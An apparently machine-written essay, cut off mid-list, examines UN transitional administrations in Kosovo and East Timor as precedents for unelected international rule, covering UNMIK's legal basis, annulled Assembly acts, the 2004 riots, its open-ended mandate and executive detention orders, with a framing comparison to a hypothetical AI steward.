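# UN transitional administrations in Kosovo and East Timor as precedents for rule by an international body

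## How the UN came to govern territory, and why the record bears on AI

A transitional administration is an international mission that governs a territory for a limited time, whereas an ordinary mission advises or monitors an existing government. In 1999 the United Nations Security Council created two. One took over Kosovo, a province of Serbia from which Serbian forces had just withdrawn after a NATO bombing campaign. The other took over East Timor, a former Portuguese colony whose people had just voted to leave Indonesia, which had ruled it since 1975. In each territory, one official appointed by the UN Secretary-General held all legislative and executive power and had charge of the courts. Residents had not elected him and could not remove him.

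The UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) still exists with reduced functions. The UN Transitional Administration in East Timor (UNTAET) governed until independence in May 2002. The UN Security Council's Resolution 1272 (1999) gave UNTAET "all legislative and executive authority" in East Timor. Its Resolution 1244 (1999) provided only for "an interim administration" in Kosovo. UN officials supplied the fuller wording for Kosovo over the following weeks and gave it legal form in UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999).

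### The Security Council and Chapter VII

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, where every UN member state has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, any non-procedural decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. The UN Security Council's voting record (1999) shows fourteen votes for the Kosovo resolution and one abstention. The East Timor resolution passed unanimously, according to a United Nations press release (1999) issued the same day.

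Unlike other UN bodies, the Security Council can bind states that disagree with it. All UN members have promised in advance to carry out its decisions, and its strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter. To use them, the Council must first determine that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications, and if those would be inadequate, it may use armed force. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters that are essentially a state's domestic affairs, but that bar does not apply to enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

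Chapter VII of the UN Charter does not mention governing territory. Its examples of measures short of force are sanctions and breaking off diplomatic relations, though the list is open. *Post-Colonial Governments of Leading Strings* (Willner-Reid, 2006), a master's thesis on the legitimacy of these missions, attributes the power to administer territory to a creative reading of the Charter. According to the thesis, the UN at first only recommended such arrangements and relied on the parties' consent, but later began to impose them as binding Chapter VII measures.

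The International Court of Justice (2010) supported this reading in its advisory opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence. It treated Resolution 1244 as binding law and described the mission as having "sole responsibility for the governance of Kosovo". It also found that the regulations issued by the head of the mission got their force from the resolution, which got its own from the UN Charter. A customs rule in Kosovo therefore drew its validity from a treaty between states, not from a local constitution or vote. On this view, Serbia kept its sovereignty over the province, but the resolution suspended Serbia's exercise of it. The court stressed that the regime was exceptional and temporary, and that the Security Council had designed it for humanitarian ends.

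UNMIK and UNTAET were subsidiary organs, meaning bodies that a main organ of the UN sets up to do part of its work. The Charter allows the Council to create as many as it needs. A subsidiary organ is part of the UN and has no constitution of its own, so the body that created it can alter or close it. This status also affected the people the missions governed. Stahn, in *Accountability And Legitimacy In Practice*, observes that the UN's governing missions regularly received the legal treatment of international organisations, including privileges and immunities, even while they did the work of a state. He calls this a double standard and adds that the UN was reluctant to set up bodies that could independently review what its administrators did.

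The Secretary-General appointed a Special Representative to lead each mission. In East Timor he also had the title of Transitional Administrator. According to the Secretary-General's July 1999 report on Kosovo (United Nations, 1999), the Special Representative could change, repeal or suspend existing laws. He could appoint anyone to the civil administration, including judges, and remove them if he found their service incompatible with the mandate (the text that grants a mission its powers and sets its tasks). He was also the final authority on what his own powers meant. Bernard Kouchner, a French doctor and politician, held the post in Kosovo from July. Sergio Vieira de Mello, a Brazilian UN official, took equivalent powers in East Timor in November (Lane, 1999, *UN sets up Timor administration*).

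### How governing differs from peacekeeping and from occupation

The UN had half a century of experience with peacekeeping but very little with governing. In 2000 a panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi reviewed UN peace operations and restated the principles of peacekeeping: the local parties consent to the force, the force is impartial, and it uses arms only in self-defence (United Nations, 2000). Peacekeepers who follow these principles leave government to others. The missions in Kosovo and East Timor, however, had to make and enforce the law, collect taxes, settle property disputes, create a banking system, run the schools and pick up the garbage. They relied on voluntary donations for much of this work, because the compulsory dues that paid for the missions did not cover local administration.

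The Brahimi panel was unsure whether the UN "should be in this business at all". It thought the UN's permanent staff would do badly the next time if they treated the 1999 missions as a one-off and did not prepare, but that states would ask them to run more such missions if they prepared well. The department that ran peacekeeping continued to run the administrations too. Chesterman (2003), in *You, the People*, a study of UN transitional administration, calls this a historical accident that persisted because governments did not want to accept governing as a proper UN task. The arrangement probably affected accountability as well. Momirov (2011), in *Accountability of International Territorial Administrations*, connects the missions' first arrangements for accountability with a peacekeeping mindset. Rules suited to soldiers on a ceasefire line are not well suited to a body that jails people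 and collects taxes.

Military occupation resembles UN administration more closely. An army that takes control of foreign territory has to govern it for a while, and the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 set rules for how it does so. Chesterman explains that under these rules the occupier may protect its own forces and must restore public order, look after public health and see that people have food. It must also respect, "unless absolutely prevented, the laws in force in the country". It may change local law only where its own security requires it to, and its power to change state institutions is limited.

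That restriction would have defeated the missions' purpose in 1999, which was to change laws and institutions. Kosovo had 756 judges and prosecutors before the UN arrived, and according to the United Nations only 30 of them were Kosovo Albanians, although Albanians were by far the largest group in the province. An administrator required to leave institutions much as he found them could hardly have rebuilt such a judiciary. The missions therefore needed a legal basis beyond occupation law, and the Security Council supplied it. They differed from occupations more in legal authority than in daily experience. Chesterman himself writes that UNMIK governed through military occupation, and that good intentions did not make its power any less imposed.

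### Earlier cases of international rule

The practice began with the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, whose Governing Commission ran the Saar, a German region on the French border, from 1920 to 1935. In 1945 the UN Charter set up the Trusteeship system, under which an outsider ruled a people, supposedly for their benefit, until they could govern themselves. Individual states governed these territories under UN supervision. The Charter also allowed the UN to govern them directly, but Willner-Reid notes that nobody ever used the provision. The UN came closer to governing a country in Cambodia in 1992 and 1993. The peace agreement placed foreign affairs, defence, finance, public security and information under the "direct control" of a UN mission. As Stahn recounts, the mission's head decided how much control was necessary and could issue directives that bound every Cambodian party. The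 UN's rule was still partial, because a council of the four Cambodian factions had delegated those powers to it and stayed in place. The 1999 missions in Kosovo and East Timor started with no local government above or beside them. The other main cases are West New Guinea (1962–63), Eastern Slavonia in Croatia (1996–98), Bosnia from 1995, and Gaza, for which the Security Council authorised a Board of Peace in 2025.

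### Accountability, upward and downward

A person or body is accountable if it must disclose what it does, justify this to someone, and bear consequences if the justification fails. If it faces no consequences, its disclosures and justifications are closer to public relations.

It also matters whom a mission answers to, and a mission with a mandate could answer to either of two groups. Upward accountability means answering to whoever granted the power. A branch manager who sends monthly figures to head office, explains a bad quarter and may lose the job over it is accountable upward. Downward accountability means answering to the people subject to the power. A mayor who publishes the town's accounts, defends them at a public meeting and then faces the voters is accountable downward. Those in power can fully satisfy one group while failing the other, as when head office is delighted with a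 manager whom every customer detests.

The older systems of international rule had devices of both kinds, but most were weak. Under the Charter, a state that governed a trust territory had to send the General Assembly an annual report based on a set questionnaire. The Assembly and its Trusteeship Council could also arrange visits to the territory and accept petitions. Petitions modestly linked the two directions, because they let inhabitants appeal directly to the body that supervised their ruler. However, the supervisors examined petitions in consultation with the administration that the inhabitants were complaining about. Neither of the 1999 resolutions contains a right of petition.

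The Saar had an elected Advisory Council, which the Governing Commission was supposed to consult before issuing decrees. Stahn reproduces a protest of June 1923 in which the leaders of the Saar's political parties complained that the Commission had published some decrees without consulting the Council and had never let its votes change anything important. They also wanted to know how the Commission spent their taxes. Each decree opened by stating that the elected representatives had given their views, and the leaders said people had come to see this as an insult. The note gives only the aggrieved politicians' side, but its complaint is precise. In the terms above, it concerns missing disclosure about money and votes that had no consequences.

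In 1999, both missions were formally accountable to the Security Council, and the Secretary-General had to report to it on them periodically. They had much less formal accountability to the people they governed. The Council stressed that UNTAET needed to "consult and cooperate closely" with the East Timorese, but UNTAET still made the decisions. Willner-Reid concludes that other checks on the administrations were weaker than in an ordinary state, even though there were no elections to restrain them, and describes oversight as lax at best, both internationally and locally.

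The main defence of governing without local control is that the task required it. Chesterman, who is critical of how the missions went, argues that it is inaccurate to claim that such an administration depends on local consent or "ownership", because if genuine local control were possible, the administration would be unnecessary. He thinks the pretence also does harm, because people notice when it is insincere. He would rather the UN admit that it is practising a temporary and benevolent autocracy, and be clear about its aims and how its relationship with the local population will change over time.

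This seems to explain why an administrator might have to decide things without the support of a local majority, but it does not answer the critics' broader question of why he should be free of courts, auditors or an independent complaints body, none of which requires an election. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether such checks would have made the work impossible in a ruined territory or only less convenient. The answer may differ between the first chaotic months and the fifth year.

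### The comparison with an AI steward

An AI steward is a highly capable AI system with authority to govern, granted by a treaty or a UN mandate. Its decisions would bind people, as a Special Representative's regulations did, rather than only advise ministers. UNMIK and UNTAET are a natural comparison because in both, states granted the power and an appointee exercised it. The case for the appointee rested on competence (the UN promised Kosovo international staff with professional experience of running public services) and on good intentions, which few people doubted. The people he governed did not choose him. The East Timorese had voted for a transition to independence under UN authority, but they had no vote on who would run it or how. Supporters of an AI steward could make the same case more strongly, citing greater ability and perhaps a lack of personal ambition. Momirov prefaces his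 study with James Madison's remark of 1788 that if angels governed, no controls on government would be necessary. The UN missions are a fair test of how far an administration with good motives can do without such controls. The comparison has limits, because an AI system differs from a diplomat in ways that affect what it could do and how anyone could correct it, but those limits are easier to judge after the cases themselves.

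## Kosovo: government by one UN administrator, and a mission that has not been closed

In June 1999 Kosovo had no working government, though many people wanted to govern it. Serbian officials had left with the army and police. The war and expulsions by Serbian forces had driven more than 800,000 people, nearly all of them Albanians, into neighbouring countries. Most came home within weeks, faster than the UN could send staff. Tens of thousands of Serbs and Roma then left, many because Albanians attacked or threatened them.

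Ibrahim Rugova, a literary scholar, had led an unofficial "Republic of Kosovo" through the 1990s, with its own schools and clinics. Hashim Thaçi headed a rival provisional government formed by the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), the guerrilla force that had fought Serbia, and KLA men were taking over town halls and installing mayors. Serbs in the north and in scattered enclaves still looked to Belgrade as their government. UNMIK therefore had competitors from its first day, and much of its early rule-making was meant to displace them.

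### The compromise in Resolution 1244

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1244 on 10 June 1999, one day after officers from NATO and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (then Serbia and Montenegro) had agreed on the terms of the Serbian withdrawal. The text had to be acceptable to Russia and China, which had opposed the bombing, and to the NATO states that had carried it out, so it included provisions that each side could cite in support of its position.

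For Belgrade and Moscow, the resolution reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty and territorial integrity and provided for the people of Kosovo to have "substantial autonomy" within Yugoslavia. For the Albanians and their Western supporters, it gave the mission the task of facilitating a political process to determine Kosovo's future status, taking into account the Rambouillet accords, a draft peace agreement that Yugoslavia had refused to sign in March 1999. Under that draft, an international meeting was to be held after three years to find a mechanism for a final settlement. The meeting was to consider the will of the people, among other things. Albanians made up about nine tenths of the population, and there was little doubt that they wanted independence.

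The mission's tasks formed a rough sequence. It was to run basic civil administration for as long as necessary, organise provisional institutions and hold elections, and hand over its administrative responsibilities as those institutions took shape. In a final stage, it was to oversee the transfer of authority to whatever institutions a political settlement produced. The resolution set no date for that settlement or procedure for reaching it, and did not specify who would make the final decision.

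This gap weakened accountability from the start. An official can answer for his progress towards a goal only if the people who appointed him agree on the goal. The Council's members agreed on autonomy for the time being but disagreed about what should follow. Some would therefore see any work a Special Representative did to build up Kosovo's institutions as part of his job, while others would see it as a breach of the mandate.

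### One signature

Bernard Kouchner signed Regulation 1999/1 on 25 July 1999 and backdated it to 10 June. The regulation gave legal form to the Special Representative's powers and put UNMIK in charge of property in Kosovo that belonged to the Yugoslav or Serbian state. There was a great deal of such property because the economy had been socialist.

The regulation went further on personnel than the Secretary-General's report of that month, which had at least tied removal to incompatibility with the mandate. It sets out no grounds for dismissal and provides for no hearing or appeal. Judges therefore had no more formal protection than clerks, although they were supposed to apply the law to everyone, including the administration. Later regulations created councils that advised on judicial appointments and discipline, but the Special Representative kept the final decision.

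Making a law took few steps. A department of the mission prepared a draft, UNMIK's legal office revised it, and UN lawyers in New York reviewed the more important texts. Local lawyers on an advisory council could comment. The Special Representative then signed the regulation, which took effect on the date it gave, sometimes one already past. UNMIK had to issue each regulation in Albanian, Serbian and English and publish it widely, but the English version prevailed if the three differed. The translations often came late, so a local judge could for a time be bound by a text he could not read. Kouchner used this process to set up a customs service at the end of August 1999. Two days later he used it to legalize business in foreign currency, which in practice meant the Deutsche Mark, though in most countries a change of currency would take a parliament some months.

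The Special Representative did not run everything himself. UNMIK had four divisions, which it called pillars, each under a deputy who answered to him.

| Pillar | Task | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| I, until mid-2000 | Humanitarian relief | The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) |
| I, from 2001 | Police and justice | The United Nations |
| II | Civil administration | The United Nations |
| III | Elections, democratic institutions and human rights | The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) |
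| IV | Economic reconstruction | The European Union |

The arrangement brought in money and expertise that the UN lacked. It also made it less clear who answered to whom, because the deputies from the OSCE and the EU had head offices in Vienna and Brussels with their own budgets and priorities. The Special Representative held all legislative and executive power but could not give orders to the troops. KFOR, the NATO-led force that the same resolution authorised, had its own commander, and the resolution called only for close coordination between him and the Special Representative.

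Six people served as UN administrator between July 1999 and June 2008, for an average of about a year and a half each. Few stayed long enough to deal with the results of their larger decisions.

### The dispute over which law applied

The first serious test of this system was deciding which laws were in force. Regulation 1999/1 kept the laws that had applied before 24 March 1999, the day the bombing began, except where they conflicted with human rights standards, the mandate or UNMIK's own regulations. Legally, this was the cautious choice, because it disturbed the existing order as little as possible, much as the law of occupation would have required, and fitted a resolution that left Yugoslavia's sovereignty in place.

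Most Albanian judges and lawyers took UNMIK's regulation, which kept the laws of the 1990s in force, as an insult. In March 1989 Serbia had stripped Kosovo of the autonomy it had under the Yugoslav constitution of 1974, and in the following years the Serbian authorities had dismissed Albanians from the courts, police, schools and hospitals. Some of the laws from that period were plainly discriminatory, such as those restricting property sales between Serbs and Albanians. Others were ordinary criminal or commercial provisions, but the judges whom UNMIK had just appointed objected to the laws' origin as much as to their content. Some judges resigned, and many of the rest ignored the regulation and applied the criminal code that Kosovo had used as an autonomous province.

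UNMIK held out for several months and then gave way. On 12 December 1999 Kouchner signed Regulation 1999/24, which made the law of Kosovo consist of UNMIK's own regulations and the law in force on 22 March 1989, the day before Kosovo's assembly, under heavy pressure from Belgrade, approved the loss of autonomy. Courts could still apply a later law if it did not discriminate and the older laws did not cover the matter. Criminal defendants were entitled to the most lenient provision in force at any time since 22 March 1989. Kouchner also backdated the regulation to 10 June, so formally the law he had proclaimed in July had never applied.

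The episode is evidence both for and against government without local consent. A handful of international officials chose a legal system for about two million people without a vote, and took almost five months to change it after those who had to use it objected. The judges had no right to be heard and no body to which they could appeal, but they got their way because UNMIK could not run courts without them. Such pressure is a real check on a ruler, but only people whose labour the ruler needs can apply it. Kosovo's Serbs had much less of this leverage, and they saw the return to the law of 1989 as another step away from Serbia, taken by a mission that was supposed to leave the question of Kosovo's status open.

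The new rule also caused practical problems. The codes of 1989 belonged to a one-party socialist state and barely covered modern companies or organised crime. Judges also had to set aside any provision that conflicted with a list of international human rights treaties, which few of them had studied. In a criminal case, a court might need to compare an old provincial code, a federal Yugoslav code, a recent UNMIK regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights to decide how long a suspect could be held. The Special Representatives sometimes overrode judges who had ordered a detainee's release, using executive orders to keep the person in detention.

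### From consultation to an elected Assembly

UNMIK shared power in stages, and at each stage the administrator kept the final decision. The Kosovo Transitional Council, which first met in July 1999, had a dozen representatives of the main Albanian parties, the Serbs and smaller communities. Its role was consultative, so Kouchner asked for its views but did not have to follow them. Meanwhile, Thaçi's and Rugova's rival governments kept operating outside the council.

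In December 1999 Kouchner offered their leaders a better bargain. If they dissolved their parallel governments, they could take part in a Joint Interim Administrative Structure. Its top body, the Interim Administrative Council, had eight seats, four for UNMIK officials and four for Kosovo's political leaders, including one for a Serb. Twenty departments below it, such as health, education and justice, each had one international and one local head. The council could recommend new regulations, and if the Special Representative decided against its members' views, he had to give them his reasons in writing. This modestly improved accountability, but the third element, consequences, was still missing, because nothing happened if local leaders found his reasons poor.

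Municipal elections followed in October 2000, and elections for a Kosovo-wide Assembly in November 2001. Rugova's party came first in both. In May 2001 Kouchner's successor Hans Haekkerup, a former Danish defence minister, issued the Constitutional Framework for Provisional Self-Government as an UNMIK regulation, which as usual needed only his signature. A joint working group of local and international lawyers had negotiated over the text, but the Albanian members did not get the referendum on final status that they wanted, and the Serbs thought the document went too far towards statehood.

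The Framework set up an Assembly with 120 seats. Parties won 100 of them in proportion to their votes, and the other 20 were reserved for minorities, including ten for Serbs. The Assembly elected a president, who proposed a prime minister. These institutions took over education, health, the environment, agriculture, culture and much of economic policy.

The list of what the Special Representative kept was at least as long. Its main items were:

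- the power to dissolve the Assembly and call new elections if he judged that the institutions were acting against Resolution 1244;
- final say over the limits of the budget, and control of monetary policy and customs;
- the final decision on appointing, disciplining and removing judges and prosecutors, and authority over the police and prisons;
- treaties and other dealings with foreign states;
- the management of public and state property, and the protection of minorities' rights.

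Even where the Assembly was free to legislate, a bill became law only when the Special Representative promulgated it. Under a general clause, nothing in the Framework reduced his authority to carry out Resolution 1244, so his powers were not limited to those on the reserved list. He could amend the Framework himself, while the Assembly could only request an amendment, with the support of two thirds of its members. The Framework provided for a special chamber of the Supreme Court to decide disputes about its meaning, but UNMIK never set it up.

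Voters in Kosovo could now remove a prime minister, but not the officials who controlled the police, the courts, the borders and the money. This muddled accountability to voters, because the elected government, which lacked these powers, could blame UNMIK for crime or unemployment, and UNMIK could reply that Kosovo had an elected government.

### Acts that the administrator annulled

The Assembly soon reached the limits of its powers. In 2001 Belgrade and Macedonia had agreed on their common border, part of which runs along Kosovo's edge, without consulting Kosovo's representatives. Villagers said they lost pasture under the agreement. On 23 May 2002 the Assembly passed a resolution on protecting Kosovo's territorial integrity that rejected the agreement. Michael Steiner, the German diplomat then serving as Special Representative, declared the resolution null and void the same day, and the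 Security Council publicly backed him the next day.

In July 2004 the Assembly voted for wide-ranging changes to the Constitutional Framework, one of which would have allowed a referendum on independence. UNMIK replied immediately that the Assembly had no power to make them. The International Court of Justice later noted that successive Special Representatives had treated several such initiatives between 2002 and 2005 as beyond the Assembly's powers.

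These decisions can reasonably be defended. Resolution 1244 left final status to a political process, and Russia and Serbia had not agreed to a process in which one community's elected majority settled the matter by vote. If Steiner had let the border resolution stand, he would have faced a dispute with two governments, soon after an armed conflict in Macedonia. In both cases the administrator enforced a limit that the Council had set. The defence is weaker on how the limit was applied. The Special Representative decided where the limit lay, judged that the Assembly had exceeded it and imposed the remedy, in the first case within hours, and no court could overrule him.

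### "Standards before status" and the riots of March 2004

By 2002 Kosovo's unresolved status was hindering other progress. Investors could not tell which state's law would apply in ten years, and politicians had little reason to use their influence for anything except independence. In April 2002 Steiner responded by presenting the Security Council with a policy that became known as "standards before status". Kosovo would have to meet benchmarks in eight areas before talks about its status began. The areas were democratic institutions, the rule of law, freedom of movement, the return of refugees, the economy, property rights, dialogue with Belgrade, and the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency service staffed largely by former KLA fighters.

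The policy was nominally a way to ensure accountability, but it had an unelected mission assess elected institutions. The mission also judged them partly on its own work, since UNMIK ran the police and the courts and KFOR was responsible for security. Those services determined whether a displaced Serb could safely go home. Many Albanians concluded that the standards were a way to delay a decision the great powers did not want to make. UNMIK published the detailed benchmarks in December 2003, and the powers most involved in Kosovo promised a review in mid-2005.

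On 15 March 2004 someone shot and wounded a Serb teenager near Pristina, and Serbs blocked the main road to the south in protest. The next day three Albanian boys drowned in the Ibar river, and local media reported that Serbs had chased them into the water. UNMIK later found no evidence for that story. On 17 and 18 March crowds totalling tens of thousands of Albanians attacked Serb, Roma and Ashkali homes across Kosovo, along with Orthodox churches and UNMIK's own offices and vehicles.

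Nineteen people died, eleven Albanians and eight Serbs, according to the Secretary-General's report to the Council the following month. More than 950 were injured, including international police and soldiers. The rioters damaged or destroyed about 730 houses and 36 churches, monasteries and other religious or cultural sites. Some 4,000 people fled, many of whom had only recently returned. In several places KFOR and UNMIK police evacuated the residents and left their houses to burn. Almost five years after it began, the mission could not provide the most basic service of a government, protection, to the people who most needed it.

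There had been some warning in the surveys. From 2002 the United Nations Development Programme regularly asked people in Kosovo whether they were satisfied with UNMIK's work. In late 2002 close to two thirds said they were. By the spring of 2004 the figure was under a third, and it did not return to its early level. The fall is weak evidence that people minded UNMIK's lack of accountability as such, because elected institutions also lost support in later rounds and respondents were angry above all about unemployment and the lack of a decision on status. It does show, however, that a steep and public loss of confidence had no formal effect. An elected government with those figures would have expected to lose the next election, but UNMIK did not face elections, and nobody at UN headquarters was obliged to act on the surveys.

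After the riots, Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, asked the Norwegian diplomat Kai Eide to review the situation. Eide reported in the summer of 2004 that the international presence had misread the mood of the population and that "standards before status" had lost its credibility. He proposed a shorter list of priorities, a faster transfer of powers and an earlier start to talks on status. In a second report in October 2005, he found that progress on the standards was uneven and that the position of minorities was particularly poor. He still advised starting the talks, because waiting was unlikely to produce a better moment, and the Council agreed. Many Serbs concluded at the time that violence had moved the timetable after petitions and votes had failed to, and that conclusion is hard to avoid. When people cannot correct an administration by ordinary means, some of them have a reason to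 try violence.

### Independence without a decision by the Council

Annan appointed Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, to lead the talks. They ran through 2006 and into 2007 without bringing the two sides closer. Serbia offered wide autonomy, and Kosovo's Albanian leaders would accept only independence. In March 2007 Ahtisaari recommended independence under international supervision, with extensive protection for Serb municipalities. He also advised that international administration should end because it could not give Kosovo a working economy or a clear political future. Under his plan, UNMIK's mandate would expire after a 120-day transition, and its remaining authority would pass to Kosovo's own institutions.

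That required a new resolution. Russia made clear that it would veto any settlement that Serbia rejected, and in July 2007 the Western members gave up on their draft. Another round of talks had failed by December. On 17 February 2008 Kosovo's elected representatives declared independence, and the United States and most EU members soon recognised the new state.

At Serbia's request, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the declaration was legal. In 2010 the court advised, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had not violated international law. It reasoned that the signatories had not acted as the provisional Assembly that UNMIK had created, so the limits on that Assembly did not bind them. Its evidence included the silence of the Special Representative, who had annulled earlier acts that exceeded the Assembly's powers but did not annul this one.

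Kosovo's new constitution took effect in June 2008 and gave no role to a UN administrator. The Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, then shrank UNMIK and described the UN's position as neutral on Kosovo's status. Later that year an EU mission took over much of the work on police and justice. The Security Council never repealed Resolution 1244 or voted to end the administration. UNMIK stopped governing because the people it governed no longer treated it as the government, and several powerful states supported them.

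Events in early 2026 illustrate how much less power UNMIK has than it had in 2001. Security Council Report's *Kosovo Briefing* (2026), a note by an organisation that tracks the Council's work, reports that Kosovo's president tried in March to dissolve the Assembly after it missed a deadline for electing her successor. The Constitutional Court ruled that her decree had no legal effect. In 2001 the Special Representative had the power to dissolve the Assembly, and no court could have stopped him. Also in March 2026, new laws on foreigners and vehicle registration came into force that worried many Serbs. The EU's envoy negotiated the compromise on how to apply them, and UNMIK's part was to pass on the Serbs' concerns through the Secretary-General's report.

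### Why the mission continues

UNMIK still exists because of paragraph 19 of Resolution 1244, which established the civil mission and KFOR for an initial period of twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Mandates usually lapse on a set date unless renewed, and UNTAET's mandate in East Timor had an end date. Security Council Report describes UNMIK's open-ended mandate as unique among the peace operations that the Council routinely deals with.

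The wording of Resolution 1244 reverses the effect of the veto. When a mandate expires on a fixed date, renewing it takes nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member of the Security Council can end the mission. Under Resolution 1244, the mission continues until the Council votes to end it, which also takes nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member can keep it going. Any permanent member can also block an amendment to the mandate.

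The drafters had a recent reason to avoid a fixed term. In February 1999 China had vetoed the renewal of a small UN force in Macedonia, a few weeks after Macedonia established relations with Taiwan, and the force had to leave although most of the Council thought it useful. With a fixed term in Kosovo, Russia or China could have vetoed any renewal, or demanded concessions each year for allowing it. The open-ended clause gave the administration stability in its early years, which was useful while it was trying to set up courts and banks. But the Council as a whole gave up its simplest means of control. A body that must renew a power every year has to look at how the power is being used, and can attach conditions. Under Resolution 1244 the Council receives and discusses a report from the Secretary-General, and the mission continues regardless of what members say in the discussion.

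In 1999 the clause protected a Western-backed mission against Russia and China. By the mid-2020s the positions had switched. Security Council Report notes that the United States called UNMIK a "bloated peacekeeping mission without peacekeepers" in October 2025. Denmark and the United Kingdom thought a strategic review was overdue, while Russia opposed any change to the mandate or the budget. The Council was still considering a possible review at its April 2026 meeting, according to the UN's own account, UN News' *Kosovo mission head warns ‘mistrust’ threatens post-election stability* (2026).

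The Council took up the matter again on 20 October 2026, when Peter Due, the Special Representative since January, presented the half-yearly report. The report found that overall security in Kosovo had remained stable between mid-March and mid-September, according to *Predstavnica SAD-a pri UN-u* (2026), an Anadolu agency story in Oslobođenje. Tammy Bruce, the deputy US representative, asked the Council to close the mission. *SHBA-ja godet fort në OKB* (2026), in the Kosovo newspaper Zëri, reports her argument that Kosovo has changed greatly since 1999, that UNMIK has no significant role in governing it, and that KFOR, the EU, the OSCE and other UN agencies are better placed to do its remaining work. She added that keeping a mission open after it has finished its job helps nobody and might harm vulnerable groups.

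Russia and China wanted the mission to continue (Newsmax Balkans, *Sednica SB UN o Kosovu*, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council to support UNMIK's work and said any solution should be within the framework of Resolution 1244 (Sufaj, *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën*, 2026). Russia's Vasily Nebenzya described the situation as fragile and accused the authorities in Pristina of abuses against Serbs. He urged the Council to signal that it would not tolerate breaches of the resolution, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Rusija u SB UN*, 2026).

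The Western members were not united either. France fully supported keeping the mission, as Sufaj reports, while the United Kingdom asked for a strategic review of its role, tasks and funding. Even if Russia and China agreed to close UNMIK, France could keep it open with a veto, though it would be unlikely to use one against its allies.

Little of the argument concerned how well UNMIK does its job. Russia and China do not recognise Kosovo as a state and support Serbia's claim to it, and they can point to the mission's existence as evidence that Kosovo's status is still open. The United States recognised Kosovo in 2008 and would like to treat the question as settled. France ties the mandate to the normalisation of relations between Serbia and Kosovo, for which no date is set. An outside observer might well agree with Bruce that a mission with no government left to run should close, or side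 with the Kosovo Serbs, who would lose one of the few international bodies that report on their complaints. But a permanent member can veto closure without giving reasons, so the decision need not depend on the merits of these arguments.

The people UNMIK was set up to govern have the weakest position in these Council meetings. Neither Serbia nor Kosovo has a vote, but Serbia takes part as a state, under the rule for UN members whose interests a debate affects. The Council invites Kosovo's representative under a different rule, which covers individuals who can supply it with information.

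The mission can still be reduced in two ways that no permanent member can veto. The Secretary-General can reorganise it within the existing mandate, as Ban did in 2008. The General Assembly, where each state has one vote, approves its budget, so a large enough majority could cut UNMIK down to a small office. The Council would still hear a report on it twice a year.

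## Kosovo: detention by order, legal immunity and courts without jurisdiction

UNMIK had good reasons to distrust the courts it had set up. Hardly any Serbs would serve in them, and Albanian judges received threats if they seemed likely to rule against Albanian defendants. *No Exit Without Judiciary* (Day, 2006) describes prosecutors who asked for the release of Albanian fighters while keeping Serbs in custody for the same crimes. In February 2000 judges in the divided town of Mitrovica freed a group of Albanians almost as soon as police had brought them in, although witnesses had seen them hijack an ambulance. UNMIK responded by appointing foreign judges and prosecutors, first in Mitrovica and from May 2000 throughout Kosovo. Local judges could still outvote the foreign judges, so at the end of 2000 the Special Representative gave himself the power to set up panels with a foreign majority.

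UNMIK had appointed the foreign judges to counter bias and intimidation. But in the two best-known cases of executive detention, the Special Representative overrode foreign judges rather than local ones.

### Release orders that the administrator overrode

KFOR, the NATO-led force, started the practice of detention by order. In November 1999 a judge ordered the release of two suspects, but KFOR's commander kept them in custody. An international judge ruled in July 2000 that only the courts could order detention. Marshall and Inglis (2003) recount in *The Disempowerment of Human Rights–Based Justice in the United Nations Mission in Kosovo* that KFOR disregarded that principle again the same month. It detained Afrim Zeqiri, an Albanian suspected of killing a Serb boy in the village of Cernica, after an international investigating judge had freed him. KFOR claimed the authority to do this itself,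 but its commander also asked the Special Representative, Bernard Kouchner, to approve. On 18 August 2000 Kouchner ordered that Zeqiri stay in custody, and Zeqiri could not challenge the order in any court.

The prosecution later lapsed, and UNMIK changed the law to revive it. Regulation 2001/2, of January 2001, allowed an international prosecutor to take up a case that another prosecutor had abandoned. Marshall and Inglis point out that prosecutors could use this provision only within thirty days, and conclude that UNMIK wrote it for Zeqiri alone. A court acquitted him for lack of evidence in 2002, after he had spent almost two years in detention.

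The second case began in February 2001, when a remote-controlled bomb hit a Niš Express bus, the first in a convoy that KFOR was escorting into Kosovo from southern Serbia. It killed eleven Serbs, including a two-year-old girl. British soldiers arrested several Albanians in March, and a court ordered four of them detained for a month. The OSCE's *Review of the Criminal Justice System* (2001), written by court monitors from UNMIK's own third pillar, describes what followed. On appeal, three international judges decided that the evidence against three of the men was too weak to hold them. *Kosovo* (2002), a news report from the Institute for War & Peace Reporting (IWPR), names the three as Avdi Behluli, Çelë Gashi and Jusuf Veliu and dates the release order to 27 March. The next day Hans Haekkerup, by then Special Representative, ordered another thirty days in custody. He issued six more such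 orders, although no prosecutor had indicted the men.

The fourth man, Florim Ejupi, was the prime suspect because DNA evidence suggested he had been at the scene. The judges kept him in detention, and in May he escaped from Camp Bondsteel, the American base where KFOR was holding all four men.

The three who remained never received Haekkerup's orders, only a letter from UNMIK's justice department that quoted parts of the order. The letter did not give the reason for their detention or name the crime, so they had very little to argue against. In July UNMIK moved two of them to other prisons, where their lawyers could not get in to see them. Visits required a court's permission, and the court had lost jurisdiction over the men's detention by ordering their release. An international judge eventually signed a permit anyway. One of the lawyers, Tomë Gashi, told IWPR that he had to send his appeals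 to Haekkerup, who had signed the orders.

### The emergency defence

UNMIK never published a full statement of when it would use these powers. The OSCE pieced its reasoning together from public remarks and from a letter that the Special Representative had sent to the Secretary-General in January 2001. The letter set three conditions for an executive order:

- the case against the suspect had to be strong;
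- his release had to be a menace to public security;
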